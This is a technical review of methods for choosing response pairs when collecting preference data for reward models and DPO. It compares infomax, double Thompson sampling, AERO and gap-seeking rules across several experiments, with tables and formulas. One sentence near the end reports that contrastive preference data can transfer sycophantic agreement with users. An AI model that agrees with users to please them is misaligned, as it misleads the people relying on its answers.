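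For training, Li, Qian and colleagues fitted a reward model on top of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 6,400 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a large dataset of general instructions. Over five runs, the reward model's accuracy averaged 70.4% with the uncertainty rule and 69.0% with random selection. With a more conventional fitting method, the averages were 69.8% and 69.5%. Choosing pairs by uncertainty thus improved accuracy by at most about 1.5 percentage points, and the gain depended on how they fitted the model.

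To simulate deployment, they split the data into 20 parts and processed them in order, as if users were arriving over time. Their rule for choosing pairs of responses earned higher rewards than choosing two at random, the two with the highest estimated rewards, or the best and worst. Choosing the top two uses a reward model but does not explore, so some exploration among promising responses seems to have gained more reward than it lost while users were still being served.

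Li, Qian and colleagues did not use the training rule in deployment or report how well the deployment rule trains a final reward model. Their results therefore support having two rules but cannot show whether a reversal like the one in the summarisation experiment occurs.

### AERO and later tests of SEA

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, build directly on SEA. Their method decides which prompts need a judge at all. Each of the 20 ensemble members votes for its favourite among 20 candidates, and AERO measures how widely the votes spread using

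−Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of votes for candidate j. The result is 0 if all members agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two candidates.

For each batch, an automatic threshold separates the prompts with high disagreement from the rest. AERO sends the high-disagreement prompts to the judge, choosing each pair much as BAI-TS does. For the rest, it takes the pair about which the ensemble is most confident and uses the ensemble's prediction to label the winner. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the judge's labels, so it never trains on its own mistakes.

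AERO also discards pairs that most members predict to be nearly even. It would never send the judge A and B from the earlier example, the pair that double Thompson sampling shows. Its published algorithm uses differences in reward instead of win probabilities, so it would pair A with D, whereas BAI-TS paired A with C. These changes may suit paid annotation, but they make the selected pairs less like those a developer would want to show users.

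Singhal and colleagues reran SEA as a baseline, using newer models and general instructions instead of summaries. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the response to each of 805 instructions with a fixed reference. The number of comparisons made by the training judge is in brackets.

| Policy | Initial | Passive DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
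| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

SEA beat passive collection with all three models and used about 30% fewer comparisons. This is useful support for the earlier finding because it comes from another group and a judge that was not used in training. The evidence is weaker than the table may suggest, since the figures for passive DPO and for the 8B model come from single runs. Those for SEA and AERO with the two smaller models are averages of three runs.

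On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts, the advantage disappeared. Adjusted for style, the 8B model's scores were 17.0% before training, 17.7% with passive DPO, 15.8% with SEA and 17.2% with AERO. The margins of error overlap, so none of the methods showed a clear benefit.

SEA's savings also require more computation. Over three runs with the 1B Llama model, it generated 3.84 million candidates, ten times as many as passive DPO, and took about 170 GPU-hours instead of 67. It made about 56,000 fewer requests to the judge, which justifies the extra computation if each request means paying a person, but not if the judge is a cheap model.

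SEA and AERO request fewer labels partly because the ensemble supplies some of them, so fewer requests do not necessarily mean better pairs. When Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of AERO's own labels against the judge, 76.4% agreed. The errors seemed to do little harm to the policy. In single runs with the 1B Llama model, sending the 15% of prompts with the most disagreement to the judge gave a final win rate of 66.2% after 10,400 comparisons, while sending 65% gave 66.8% after 39,800. If nearly four times as many comparisons add so little, choosing better pairs would probably not improve the final policy much either, at least in this set-up and according to this judge.

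The choice of prompts did matter. When AERO picked the same proportion of prompts at random to send to the judge, its average win rate over three runs was lower at every number of comparisons tested.

Singhal and colleagues evaluated all of these policies offline. They say they did not study a live application learning from its users, and they did not test double Thompson sampling. Melikidze and colleagues tested both double Thompson sampling and infomax, but for building a dataset, where no user depends on the responses. None of these later studies repeats the comparison of rules on both measures. The evidence for the reversal is still three runs of each rule, in which one 1B model wrote summaries for a deterministic judge.

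## Two Google DeepMind experiments that favour different rules

Google DeepMind has run two experiments on how to choose response pairs. In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling trained a better system than infomax did. In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues used infomax and matched conventional training with less than a tenth of the comparisons. Vikranth Dwaracherla, Mohammad Asghari and Benjamin Van Roy worked on both experiments.

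Both teams measured only offline performance. Liu, Chen and colleagues ranked double Thompson sampling last on that measure, behind infomax, so the 2024 result contradicts their ranking. Asghari and colleagues report no run with double Thompson sampling, so the 2026 result does not test that ranking directly, though it appears to support it.

### A fixed policy and a learning reward model

In the 2024 experiment, the reward model learned while the policy, Gemini Nano (one of Google's smallest language models), stayed fixed. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses, the selection rule picked two, and a simulated rater chose between them. The reward model learned from these choices in batches of 32. To test it, Dwaracherla and colleagues had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts and, for each prompt, took the response the reward model scored highest.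 The win rate is the average chance that the rater would prefer this response to a single ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

The rater was a reward model built on Gemini Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on human choices collected by Anthropic. It predicted people's choices correctly about 75% of the time. Unlike the deterministic judge in the summarisation experiment, it chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. If it judged the same pair twice, it would give the same answer 62% of the time on average, which corresponds to the better response winning about 74% of votes.

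The experiment compared four selection rules. Passive sampling shows two ordinary responses. Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and picks responses with probabilities proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is the estimated reward and τ is a constant called the temperature. At a high temperature, this is nearly the same as passive sampling, while at a low temperature it almost always shows the two responses with the highest estimated rewards. Infomax and double Thompson sampling used an ensemble of ten heads.

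Averaged over five runs, double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rate and needed the fewest comparisons to reach high performance. Dwaracherla and colleagues quantify only its advantage over passive sampling. It needed roughly 3,000 comparisons to match what passive sampling achieved with 30,000.

They also expect this saving to grow with more data, because the curve that plots one rule's comparisons against another's appears concave. They say that double Thompson sampling is on the horizontal axis, but a concave curve would then mean that the saving shrinks, so they have probably swapped the axes in their description. They also call the plots inconclusive.

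Boltzmann exploration, which ignores the ensemble's disagreement, did best at low temperatures, where it picks responses that look good. It learned faster than passive sampling, but double Thompson sampling did much better still. This comparison helps answer a question that the summarisation experiment left open, which is whether an active rule gains from the ensemble's disagreement or just from picking responses that look good.

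After training on 40,000 comparisons, the ensemble and the single model predicted individual choices about equally well, so more accurate reward predictions don't seem to explain the ensemble's advantage. The ensemble was much better at predicting several choices jointly, which requires some estimate of which predictions are likely to be wrong together.

Dwaracherla and colleagues showed how this can matter using one test prompt, for which the rater had a 57.5% chance of preferring one response to another. The single model under Boltzmann exploration ended up favouring the less preferred response. The ensemble under double Thompson sampling also favoured it at times, but its members' predictions never closely agreed on that error, and further comparisons corrected it.

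### Why infomax fell behind

Infomax did very well in the early batches but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it uses comparisons on uncertain responses whether or not the answer would help to find a good one. Early on, almost any informative comparison improves the reward model's estimate of what people like. Later, much of the remaining uncertainty may concern responses that would never rank first among 100 candidates.

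This reverses the order in the theorems on single choices, where the low-regret rule did better with a limited budget before the exploring rule overtook it. In those theorems the options stay the same, so a learner that explores them all eventually collects enough data on each. Here every prompt brings 100 new responses, so infomax always has uncertain ones to compare.

The training method may have put infomax at a further disadvantage. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,200 comparisons (100 batches). If infomax spent 100 batches on doubtful responses, few comparisons between good ones would remain in the training data. The heads were also small, and the transformer beneath them stayed frozen, which limited how much they could learn about good and bad responses at once. However, the experimenters tuned each rule separately and gave infomax more training steps per batch because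 it benefited from them.

Liu, Chen and colleagues object that double Thompson sampling is designed to keep cumulative regret low, while this experiment judged it by offline performance. On that view, infomax, which Melikidze and colleagues describe as pure exploration, should have had the advantage, but it did worse. The objection still has some force, because double Thompson sampling beat only three other rules, and BAI-TS, which Liu, Chen and colleagues prefer for paid annotation, was not one of them.

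Double Thompson sampling may have come last offline in the summarisation experiment because its comparisons were less informative or because the gradients were smaller. The 2024 result favours the second explanation. The policy in that experiment was fixed, so those gradients played no part, and the comparisons from double Thompson sampling trained the better reward model, even though the noisy rater should have made its close pairs especially hard to learn from. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two experiments also used different tasks, numbers of candidates and training methods.

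### Infomax with a policy that keeps learning

The policy in the 2026 experiment was a 9-billion-weight version of Gemma, Google's family of open language models. Asghari and colleagues took 202,000 prompts on writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects from an internal collection, using 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test. As before, the simulated rater was a larger reward model that chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities. This one was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The win rate is the average probability that this rater prefers the trained policy's response to the initial policy's.

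They compared four methods:

| Method | When the policy changes | Response pair | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all choices are in | Two samples from the initial policy | No |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 choices | Two samples from the latest policy | No |
| Online | After every 64 choices | Random two of 16 candidates | Yes |
| Information-directed | After every 64 choices | Infomax among 16 candidates, with 100 ensemble members | Yes |

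The last method reached the same win rate with fewer than 20,000 choices as the offline method did with 200,000.

In all four methods, the rater's choices train only the reward model, and the policy then learns from the reward model's predictions. For a pair of responses y and y′, the online methods adjust the probability of y by an amount proportional to

P(y preferred to y′) − ½ + ε.

The "affirmative nudge" ε is a small positive constant. Each pair counts in both orders, so each response gets its own signal. Suppose the reward model gives y a 70% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the signal is +0.2 for y and −0.2 for y′. If ε were 0.05, the signals would be +0.25 and −0.15, so the policy would still move towards y, but it would move away from y′ less strongly.

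Without this small nudge, online training improved the policy for a while and then ruined it. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or slowing its learning limited the damage, but gave a lower win rate than the nudge.

Asghari and colleagues present the nudge as a practical fix and offer no theory of why it works. One possible explanation is that the policy generates its candidates using only the five most probable tokens at each step. Raising the probability of everything it generates therefore lowers the probability of less likely tokens, which may keep the text from gradually getting worse.

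A second term in the update keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own past weights. Because that average also moves, the policy can eventually drift much further than it could under a strong KL penalty towards a fixed reference. The experiment is therefore probably closer to the weak-penalty case, where the theory gives little reason to skip deliberate exploration.

### What pair selection adds

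The tenfold saving comes from the combined effect of three differences between the method and offline training: how often the policy changes, the nudge and the choice of pairs. Comparing the information-directed method with the online one is more useful for judging pair selection, because both change the policy every 64 choices and use the nudge. The online method picks two of 16 candidates at random, which is equivalent to drawing two ordinary samples, so it is a form of passive collection.

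The information-directed method learned faster. Its reward model had a slightly more elaborate head, but the same kind of head did not improve the other methods, so the advantage very likely comes from infomax.

In one respect this is better evidence than the comparison of active and passive variants in the summarisation experiment, where only the active variants could pick good responses out of 20 candidates for the policy to train on. In this experiment, both methods also trained the policy on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 16 candidates, without asking the rater about them. However, the pair shown to the rater still trains both the policy and the reward model, so infomax may help with both.

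How much of the saving comes from infomax is less clear, because Asghari and colleagues give a figure only for the full method against offline training. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, concludes from the results that the online and periodic methods help but do not match the full method. So infomax adds substantially to continual updating, but it does not account for the full factor of ten.

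The periodic method's result at 20,000 choices is weak evidence about the effect of frequent updates. The method first changes the policy after 25,600 choices, so it was still collecting data in the same way as the offline method.

Asghari and colleagues contrast their saving with the 2 to 5 times reported in earlier work on active exploration. But the baseline for SEA, the system in the summarisation experiment, was passive collection with a policy that already learned continually, which is harder to beat than offline training. If the 2026 experiment used its own online method as the baseline, its saving would be less than tenfold, and perhaps close to SEA's.

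Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from APL, but APL first picks prompts by the entropy of the policy's own responses and has no reward model to estimate what the data leave uncertain. Asghari and colleagues also tried training the policy directly on the choices, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their online method. A reward model seems to matter both for choosing pairs and for learning more from each label.

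### From a tenfold to a thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues project that with a million choices, their method would match offline training on a billion. Nobody has run either experiment. The projection comes from fitting a curve to the win rate w after n choices,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

with separate values of a and b for each method. At n = a, the win rate is 50%, which is a tie with the initial policy. The constant b sets how fast the trained policy's share of losses falls. Each doubling of n multiplies that share by 2^(−b).

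Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline choices that n efficient ones are worth. The gain then grows as

n^(b₁/b₂ − 1),

where b₁ belongs to the information-directed method and b₂ to the offline one. The paper does not give the fitted constants, but its headline figures imply their ratio. If the gain rises from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, b₁/b₂ is about 2.2.

The result is sensitive to this ratio. The gain at a million choices would be 500 if the ratio were 2.0, and about 230 if it were 1.8. Small errors in the fit could easily make that much difference.

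The offline data also stop at 200,000 choices. The new method reaches the same win rate with slightly less than a tenth as many, so the largest gain that can be observed directly is the factor of just over ten. Any larger figure depends on extrapolating the offline curve, and the thousandfold figure extrapolates it to 5,000 times as many choices as the experiment used.

The projection also uses a curve on which both methods eventually win every comparison with the initial policy. But many prompts have a short correct answer that the initial policy already gives, and the best possible result on those is a tie. If this were true of 10% of prompts, no method could exceed a win rate of 95%. A lower maximum could make the true gain smaller than projected, or larger, since offline training might level off and never reach some win rates. The Weekly Salt adds that the study used one simulator and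 no new human labels, and that the gain might not carry over to real annotators, other prompts or stronger models.

The measured tenfold gain is impressive even without the projection, and it is the only one of the two figures that a buyer can rely on heavily when deciding how many labels to buy.

### What could explain the change of rule

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that might affect the ranking of the rules:

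| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Fixed | Changes after every batch |
| Candidates per prompt | 100 | 16 |
| Possible pairs | 4,950 | 120 |
| Ensemble members | 10 | 100 |
| Transformer under the reward model | Frozen | Learns |
| Response at test time | Reward model's favourite of 100 | Policy's own |

The most natural explanation is that the policy now improves. In 2024, Gemini Nano kept generating the same mixture of good and bad responses, however much the reward model had learned. A policy that learns stops generating most of the responses that the reward model scores poorly, so infomax chooses among mostly plausible responses. The summarisation experiment fits this explanation, since its policy also learned continually and infomax beat double Thompson sampling offline.

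Infomax can choose pairs of good responses even before any training. Asghari and colleagues show the pair it chose for a reading-comprehension prompt about Executive Order 6102, the 1933 US order against hoarding gold. Both responses correctly explained that the order's main purpose was to let the Federal Reserve increase the money supply. One added a list of background points, and the other quoted the article. Either would have given a user a good answer, but the user's vote would have reflected preferred style more than accuracy. Asghari and colleagues picked this example and the one about water-rich foods for being simple and extreme, so they may not be typical.

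A shorter list of candidates also makes infomax less likely to waste a comparison on two terrible responses, because the list is less likely to contain two. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve, a list of 100 has a 67% chance of containing at least two that are more than two standard deviations below average, compared with 5% for a list of 16.

Ensemble size may matter more for infomax than for double Thompson sampling. A variance estimated from ten members is typically off by almost half its value, compared with about 14% for 100 members, assuming that their predictions are roughly bell-shaped. Infomax searches 4,950 pairs for the largest estimate, so it will tend to choose pairs whose variance the ensemble has overestimated. Dwaracherla and colleagues chose ten members because adding more barely improved double Thompson sampling, but infomax might have gained more from a larger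 ensemble.

The two experiments also used the reward model differently. In 2024 it only had to find the best of 100 responses, so knowing exactly how bad the others were had no value. In 2026 it had to supply training signals for the policy, including signals about the lowest-scoring candidates. Comparing two mediocre responses was therefore less wasteful, because the policy would later learn from the reward model's scores for similar ones. The transformer was also being trained, so a comparison of poor responses could change how the reward model represented good ones.

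Infomax may also have still been in its strong early phase. It did well at the start of the 2024 experiment too, before the small heads reached the limit of what they could learn. For a reward model with 9 billion weights, 20,000 comparisons may still be early.

None of this shows that infomax would beat double Thompson sampling in the 2026 set-up. Double Thompson sampling might do well there if small gradients held it back in the summarisation experiment, because the 2026 policy also trains on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates, however close the pair shown to the rater. Asghari and colleagues say they developed their methods by trial and error, so they may have chosen infomax because it did best in an unreported trial, or for other reasons.

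Neither team reported how good the responses were during collection, which is the more important omission for live users. Asghari and colleagues tested the policy's most probable response to each held-out prompt, which could be excellent even while infomax was showing the rater much weaker ones. The simulator had to score both responses in every pair to choose between them, so averaging those scores would have given the online performance without extra labels.

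## Experiments that grade the collected dataset

Researchers can also test a selection rule by building a dataset with it and training new models on that dataset. Melikidze and colleagues did this for nine ways of choosing pairs. Double Thompson sampling found very good responses, but its dataset improved a language model only half as much as random pairs did. Infomax did no better on that test, although its dataset produced a good reward model.

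### Thirty models and one judge

The main experiment used about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, 30 open models with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion weights wrote one response each, and a selection rule picked two. The judge, a large language model called Qwen3-235B, scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average won. The ensemble learned from each batch of 64 judgements before the rule chose the next batch. In a check against human choices, the judge agreed 63% of the time.

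Melikidze and colleagues then trained two new models on each finished dataset. Both started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model with 8 billion weights that had learned only by imitation. They trained one with DPO and tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following precise instructions), TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) and AlpacaEval 2 (general requests, judged by a language model). They trained the other as a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model scores good responses above bad ones.

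The table gives the gains over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on average on the four tests and 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

| Choice of pairs | Mean of four benchmarks | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 on the four-benchmark mean or 0.02 on RewardBench 2. They based these thresholds on how much scores varied between repeated runs.

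Reversed sampling and DeltaUCB, the two rules that select pairs for a large gap in quality, also did better with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random pairs, infomax and double Thompson sampling did with 60,000.

Gains are much larger on AlpacaEval 2 than on the other tests, so it dominates the mean. Without it, the mean gains are 0.083 for reversed sampling, 0.067 for DeltaUCB, 0.036 for random pairs, 0.019 for double Thompson sampling and 0.016 for infomax. The order stays the same, but the gap-seeking rules' lead over random pairs shrinks by about half.

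The table probably overstates those two rules' performance. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds, reversed sampling averaged 0.114 and 0.277, and DeltaUCB averaged 0.101 and 0.282. Both rules still have a large lead in fine-tuning, but they no longer beat random pairs in reward modelling. One likely reason is that Melikidze and colleagues tuned each active rule separately for each test, choosing among 12 combinations of settings by their scores on the same benchmarks. Random selection has no such settings. Infomax was tuned the same way, so its 0.297 may also be a little high.

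### Fine-tuning and reward modelling

Melikidze and colleagues conclude that minimising regret and minimising uncertainty are both "misaligned with the goal of preference data generation". Their evidence is strong for fine-tuning with DPO. They repeated the experiment on three more sets of prompts, the largest with 272,000, and both infomax and double Thompson sampling scored at least 0.02 below random pairs every time. The two rules never differed significantly from each other, whereas infomax did better offline in the summarisation experiment of Liu, Chen and colleagues.

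For reward modelling, the conclusion holds for double Thompson sampling but not for infomax. These are the gains on RewardBench 2:

| Prompts | Random | Infomax | Double Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +0.278 | +0.297 | +0.224 |
| Skywork | +0.223 | +0.244 | +0.219 |
| UltraFeedback and Skywork | +0.269 | +0.300 | +0.247 |
| Tülu 3 | +0.360 | +0.306 | +0.243 |

Infomax is significantly better than random pairs on two sets, about equal on one and clearly worse on the largest. Averaged over all four, the two are nearly equal, at 0.287 and 0.283. Reducing uncertainty therefore seems a reasonable aim for training a reward model, though it brought no overall advantage over random choice.

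Double Thompson sampling produced a worse reward model than infomax on all four sets, the opposite of what Google DeepMind found in 2024. The results may differ because the tests did. The 2024 test mainly required the reward model to tell good responses apart. RewardBench 2 also requires it to recognise bad ones, which double Thompson sampling rarely includes in its comparisons.

### Good responses and useful pairs

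The judge's scores roughly measure how good the selected responses were. They don't quite measure online performance, because the policy being trained did not write those responses. Melikidze and colleagues also had the judge score all 30 candidates, and the best one averaged 4.925. The regret of a selected pair, on the judge's scale, is 4.925 minus the pair's average score.

| Choice of pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response | Gap | Regret |
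|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 1.51 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 | 1.57 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 | 1.52 |

Double Thompson sampling kept regret low, as intended, with less than a quarter of the regret of random pairs. Reversed sampling had more than seven times as much regret as double Thompson sampling, yet it produced the best of the five datasets for fine-tuning. This is the sharpest conflict between the two goals in any of these experiments. But high regret alone doesn't make a dataset useful, because infomax had nearly as much regret as reversed sampling and fine-tuning on its dataset improved the policy least.

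Infomax picked small, older models unusually often. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to those models' erratic answers, which make the ensemble's predictions uncertain, whereas the large recent models almost always score near the maximum. As a result, the chosen responses in Infomax's pairs were mediocre. Double Thompson sampling's chosen responses were excellent, so its poor result must have another cause. Its rejected responses scored higher on average than the chosen responses in random pairs, and DPO trained the policy to make those rejected responses less likely.

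### The DPO gradient

The formula for a DPO update helps to explain why a pair of strong responses can teach so little. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. DPO can therefore treat r̂(y) = β · ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] as the policy's own implied reward and put it into the Bradley-Terry model. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

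L = −ln σ(r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻)).

The derivative of −ln σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the reference policy doesn't change during training. A step that reduces the loss therefore moves the policy's weights in the direction

−∇L = β · σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)) · [∇ln π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ln π(y⁻ | x)].

The sigmoid is the probability, under the policy's implied rewards, that the rejected response is the better one. It starts at one half, when the policy equals the reference, and falls as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. The bracketed term is the direction that makes the chosen response more probable minus the direction that makes the rejected response more probable.

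A DPO update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. These changes nearly cancel when the texts are nearly the same, and may partly cancel when only the meanings are similar. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one. If the rejected response is among them, the two parts of the update work against each other. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes a problem that can be worse than slow learning, in which DPO reduces its loss while making the preferred response less probable. In its experiments with one-word answers, when the two answers were similar in meaning, the words whose probability rose most were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one.

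When two strong responses are worded differently, the bracket is not small, but with human votes the updates still tend to cancel each other. If people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, the average first step is

β · (p − ½) · [∇ln π(y₁ | x) − ∇ln π(y₂ | x)].

For the earlier responses A and B, which are almost equally good, p − ½ is 0.05. For A and C it is 0.38, nearly eight times as much.

The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback always prefers the response it scores higher, so repeated votes on one pair would not cancel. Its choices can still cancel across prompts. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that if chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

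(π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β) · π_ref(y | x).

If the two distributions are the same, the policy stays at the reference. Double Thompson sampling comes close to this case because both responses in a pair tend to come from the same few strong models. Nearly all of these responses may be accurate and follow the instructions, in which case training on the pairs does little to make the policy more accurate. When β is small, the exponent 1/β would eventually magnify even slight differences between the distributions, but a few passes over a finite dataset may be too little training for this to happen.

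### The delta learning hypothesis

Reversed sampling and DeltaUCB rest on a stronger claim about contrast, the delta learning hypothesis. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning to prefer one response over a worse one, even if neither is better than what it already writes. Imitating the better response would not help the model and might harm it.

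The simplest test counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 per response before training and 4.4 after imitating responses with three headings. After DPO on pairs where a response with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The policy had learned the direction of the difference and gone far past both examples, which hardly improved the writing.

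A larger test started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, as ActiveUltraFeedback did. For every prompt, Geng and colleagues labelled a response from the 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model as chosen and one from the 1.5-billion-weight version as rejected, without using a judge. DPO on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used responses from much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements, raised it to 63.0.

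They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is a list of weights, and its skill α is the cosine of the angle between those weights and the true ones. The student learns to prefer a better teacher's labels (skill α_c) to a worse teacher's (skill α_r). In that case the update points partly towards the truth, by an amount proportional to α_c − α_r, however poor both teachers are. A student with skill α₀ can improve if

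(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α₀²) > α₀ · (overlap between the teachers' errors and the student's).

The overlap is measured on the difference between the two teachers' errors. With many weights, errors in random directions hardly overlap, so the condition usually holds. Language models trained on similar text may well share errors, so the result is less reassuring for them.

Other model developers have found the idea useful. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, found that training its reasoning model further to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning made it worse, but pairing the same texts with much weaker ones gave DPO a useful signal. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO on the resulting dataset at first lowered accuracy. Training worked after the developers switched off two mechanisms that spread work across the parts of their model, so the data probably did not cause the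 problem.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) gives indirect support. It found that a reward model scored the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one in 20–30% of pairs in popular preference datasets. Removing inconsistent and low-margin pairs improved the trained models.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis on mathematical reasoning in *Decomposing the Delta*. Taking the chosen responses from stronger models barely changed results in mathematics, but steadily improved them in science and programming, which the training data did not cover. In another test, DPO raised accuracy in mathematics from about 71% to between 72% and 73% regardless of which solutions had right answers, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. Evidently, the contrast that matters includes more than whether the final answer is correct.

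### How much contrast is enough

Geng and colleagues also trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Performance rose with the gap in quality up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two datasets made the policy worse, and in both the chosen responses came from the largest model, with 72 billion weights, and the rejected ones from models with 32 or 14 billion. Geng and colleagues suggest that training made the policy less likely to produce responses much better than its own, which could also explain the poor result of double Thompson sampling.

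The gaps in ActiveUltraFeedback only partly fit this pattern. Double Thompson sampling and infomax both have gaps below 0.55, but random pairs have a gap of 0.96 and still gain much less than reversed sampling. The levelling-off point may depend on the judge and the candidates. Melikidze and colleagues also paired the responses that the judge rated best and worst of the 30. This increased the gap to 3.32, but the gain was 0.111, no higher than with reversed sampling.

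Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response matters much more than the gap. They too trained Tülu 3 8B SFT and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 percentage points. Widening the gap while holding the chosen responses fixed added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Pairing the best response with another good one raised the win rate from 12.7% to 33.6%, close to the 36.5% from pairing it with the worst.

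That last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that comparing two good responses provides little information. But the "good" responses in the experiment may still have differed noticeably. In the controlled datasets, the smallest average gap was 1.34 reward points, at which the better response wins 79% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. The experiment did not test near-ties, which double Thompson sampling tends to produce.

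The quality of the chosen responses and the gap between chosen and rejected responses both seem necessary to explain the ActiveUltraFeedback results. Infomax had the worst chosen responses, and double Thompson sampling had the smallest gap. The gap-seeking rules avoided both problems. Good chosen responses were not enough without worse ones to compare them with. When Melikidze and colleagues limited reversed sampling to the 15 largest models, its gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017, while the 15 smallest gave 0.073.

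### Contrasts that teach the wrong lesson

A large gap can also teach the policy to copy a writing style. Melikidze and colleagues tested the hypothesis in its simplest form by always preferring Qwen3 32B's responses to Qwen3 0.6B's, without a judge. This gave the largest fine-tuning gain, 0.137, but the smallest gain on RewardBench 2, 0.100. They attribute the small RewardBench 2 gain to the lack of variety in responses from just two models.

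Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how this can happen. Suppose a share p_c of the chosen model's responses has some feature, such as bullet points, against a share p_r of the rejected model's. The best guess at the preferred response from that feature alone is right with probability

½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|.

If the shares are 80% and 20%, a model can get 80% of the labels right by looking only for bullet points. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not remove this shortcut. In one set of mathematics answers, formatting alone perfectly separated chosen from rejected responses.

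Curci and colleagues found that data from a single pair of models consistently did worse than judged data from many models. For one small model, the judged data raised the average score by 4.8 points, while the single-pair data lowered it by 0.1. These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, perhaps because the two groups trained different models. Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four models tested. Reversed sampling and DeltaUCB draw on 30 models, which should weaken shortcuts specific to one pair, although shortcuts based on features that strong models generally share, such as longer answers, could remain.

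The shortcut can also affect behaviour that nobody meant to train. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that pairs of this kind can pass on a tendency to agree with the user, even though the data are neutral.

### Training with IPO and SimPO

The poor result of double Thompson sampling depends partly on DPO. Melikidze and colleagues also trained on the same datasets with two related methods. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the two responses, and SimPO drops the reference policy and compares average probabilities per token. The table gives the mean gains on the four benchmarks.

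| Choice of pairs | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

With IPO, double Thompson sampling did about as well as random pairs and DeltaUCB. With SimPO, it did much better than with DPO but still much worse than random pairs. Both improvements over DPO needed large datasets, whereas the gap-seeking rules came close to their best results with much less data. Small but consistent differences between strong responses may add up over many pairs when the training method lets the policy move far enough from its starting point.

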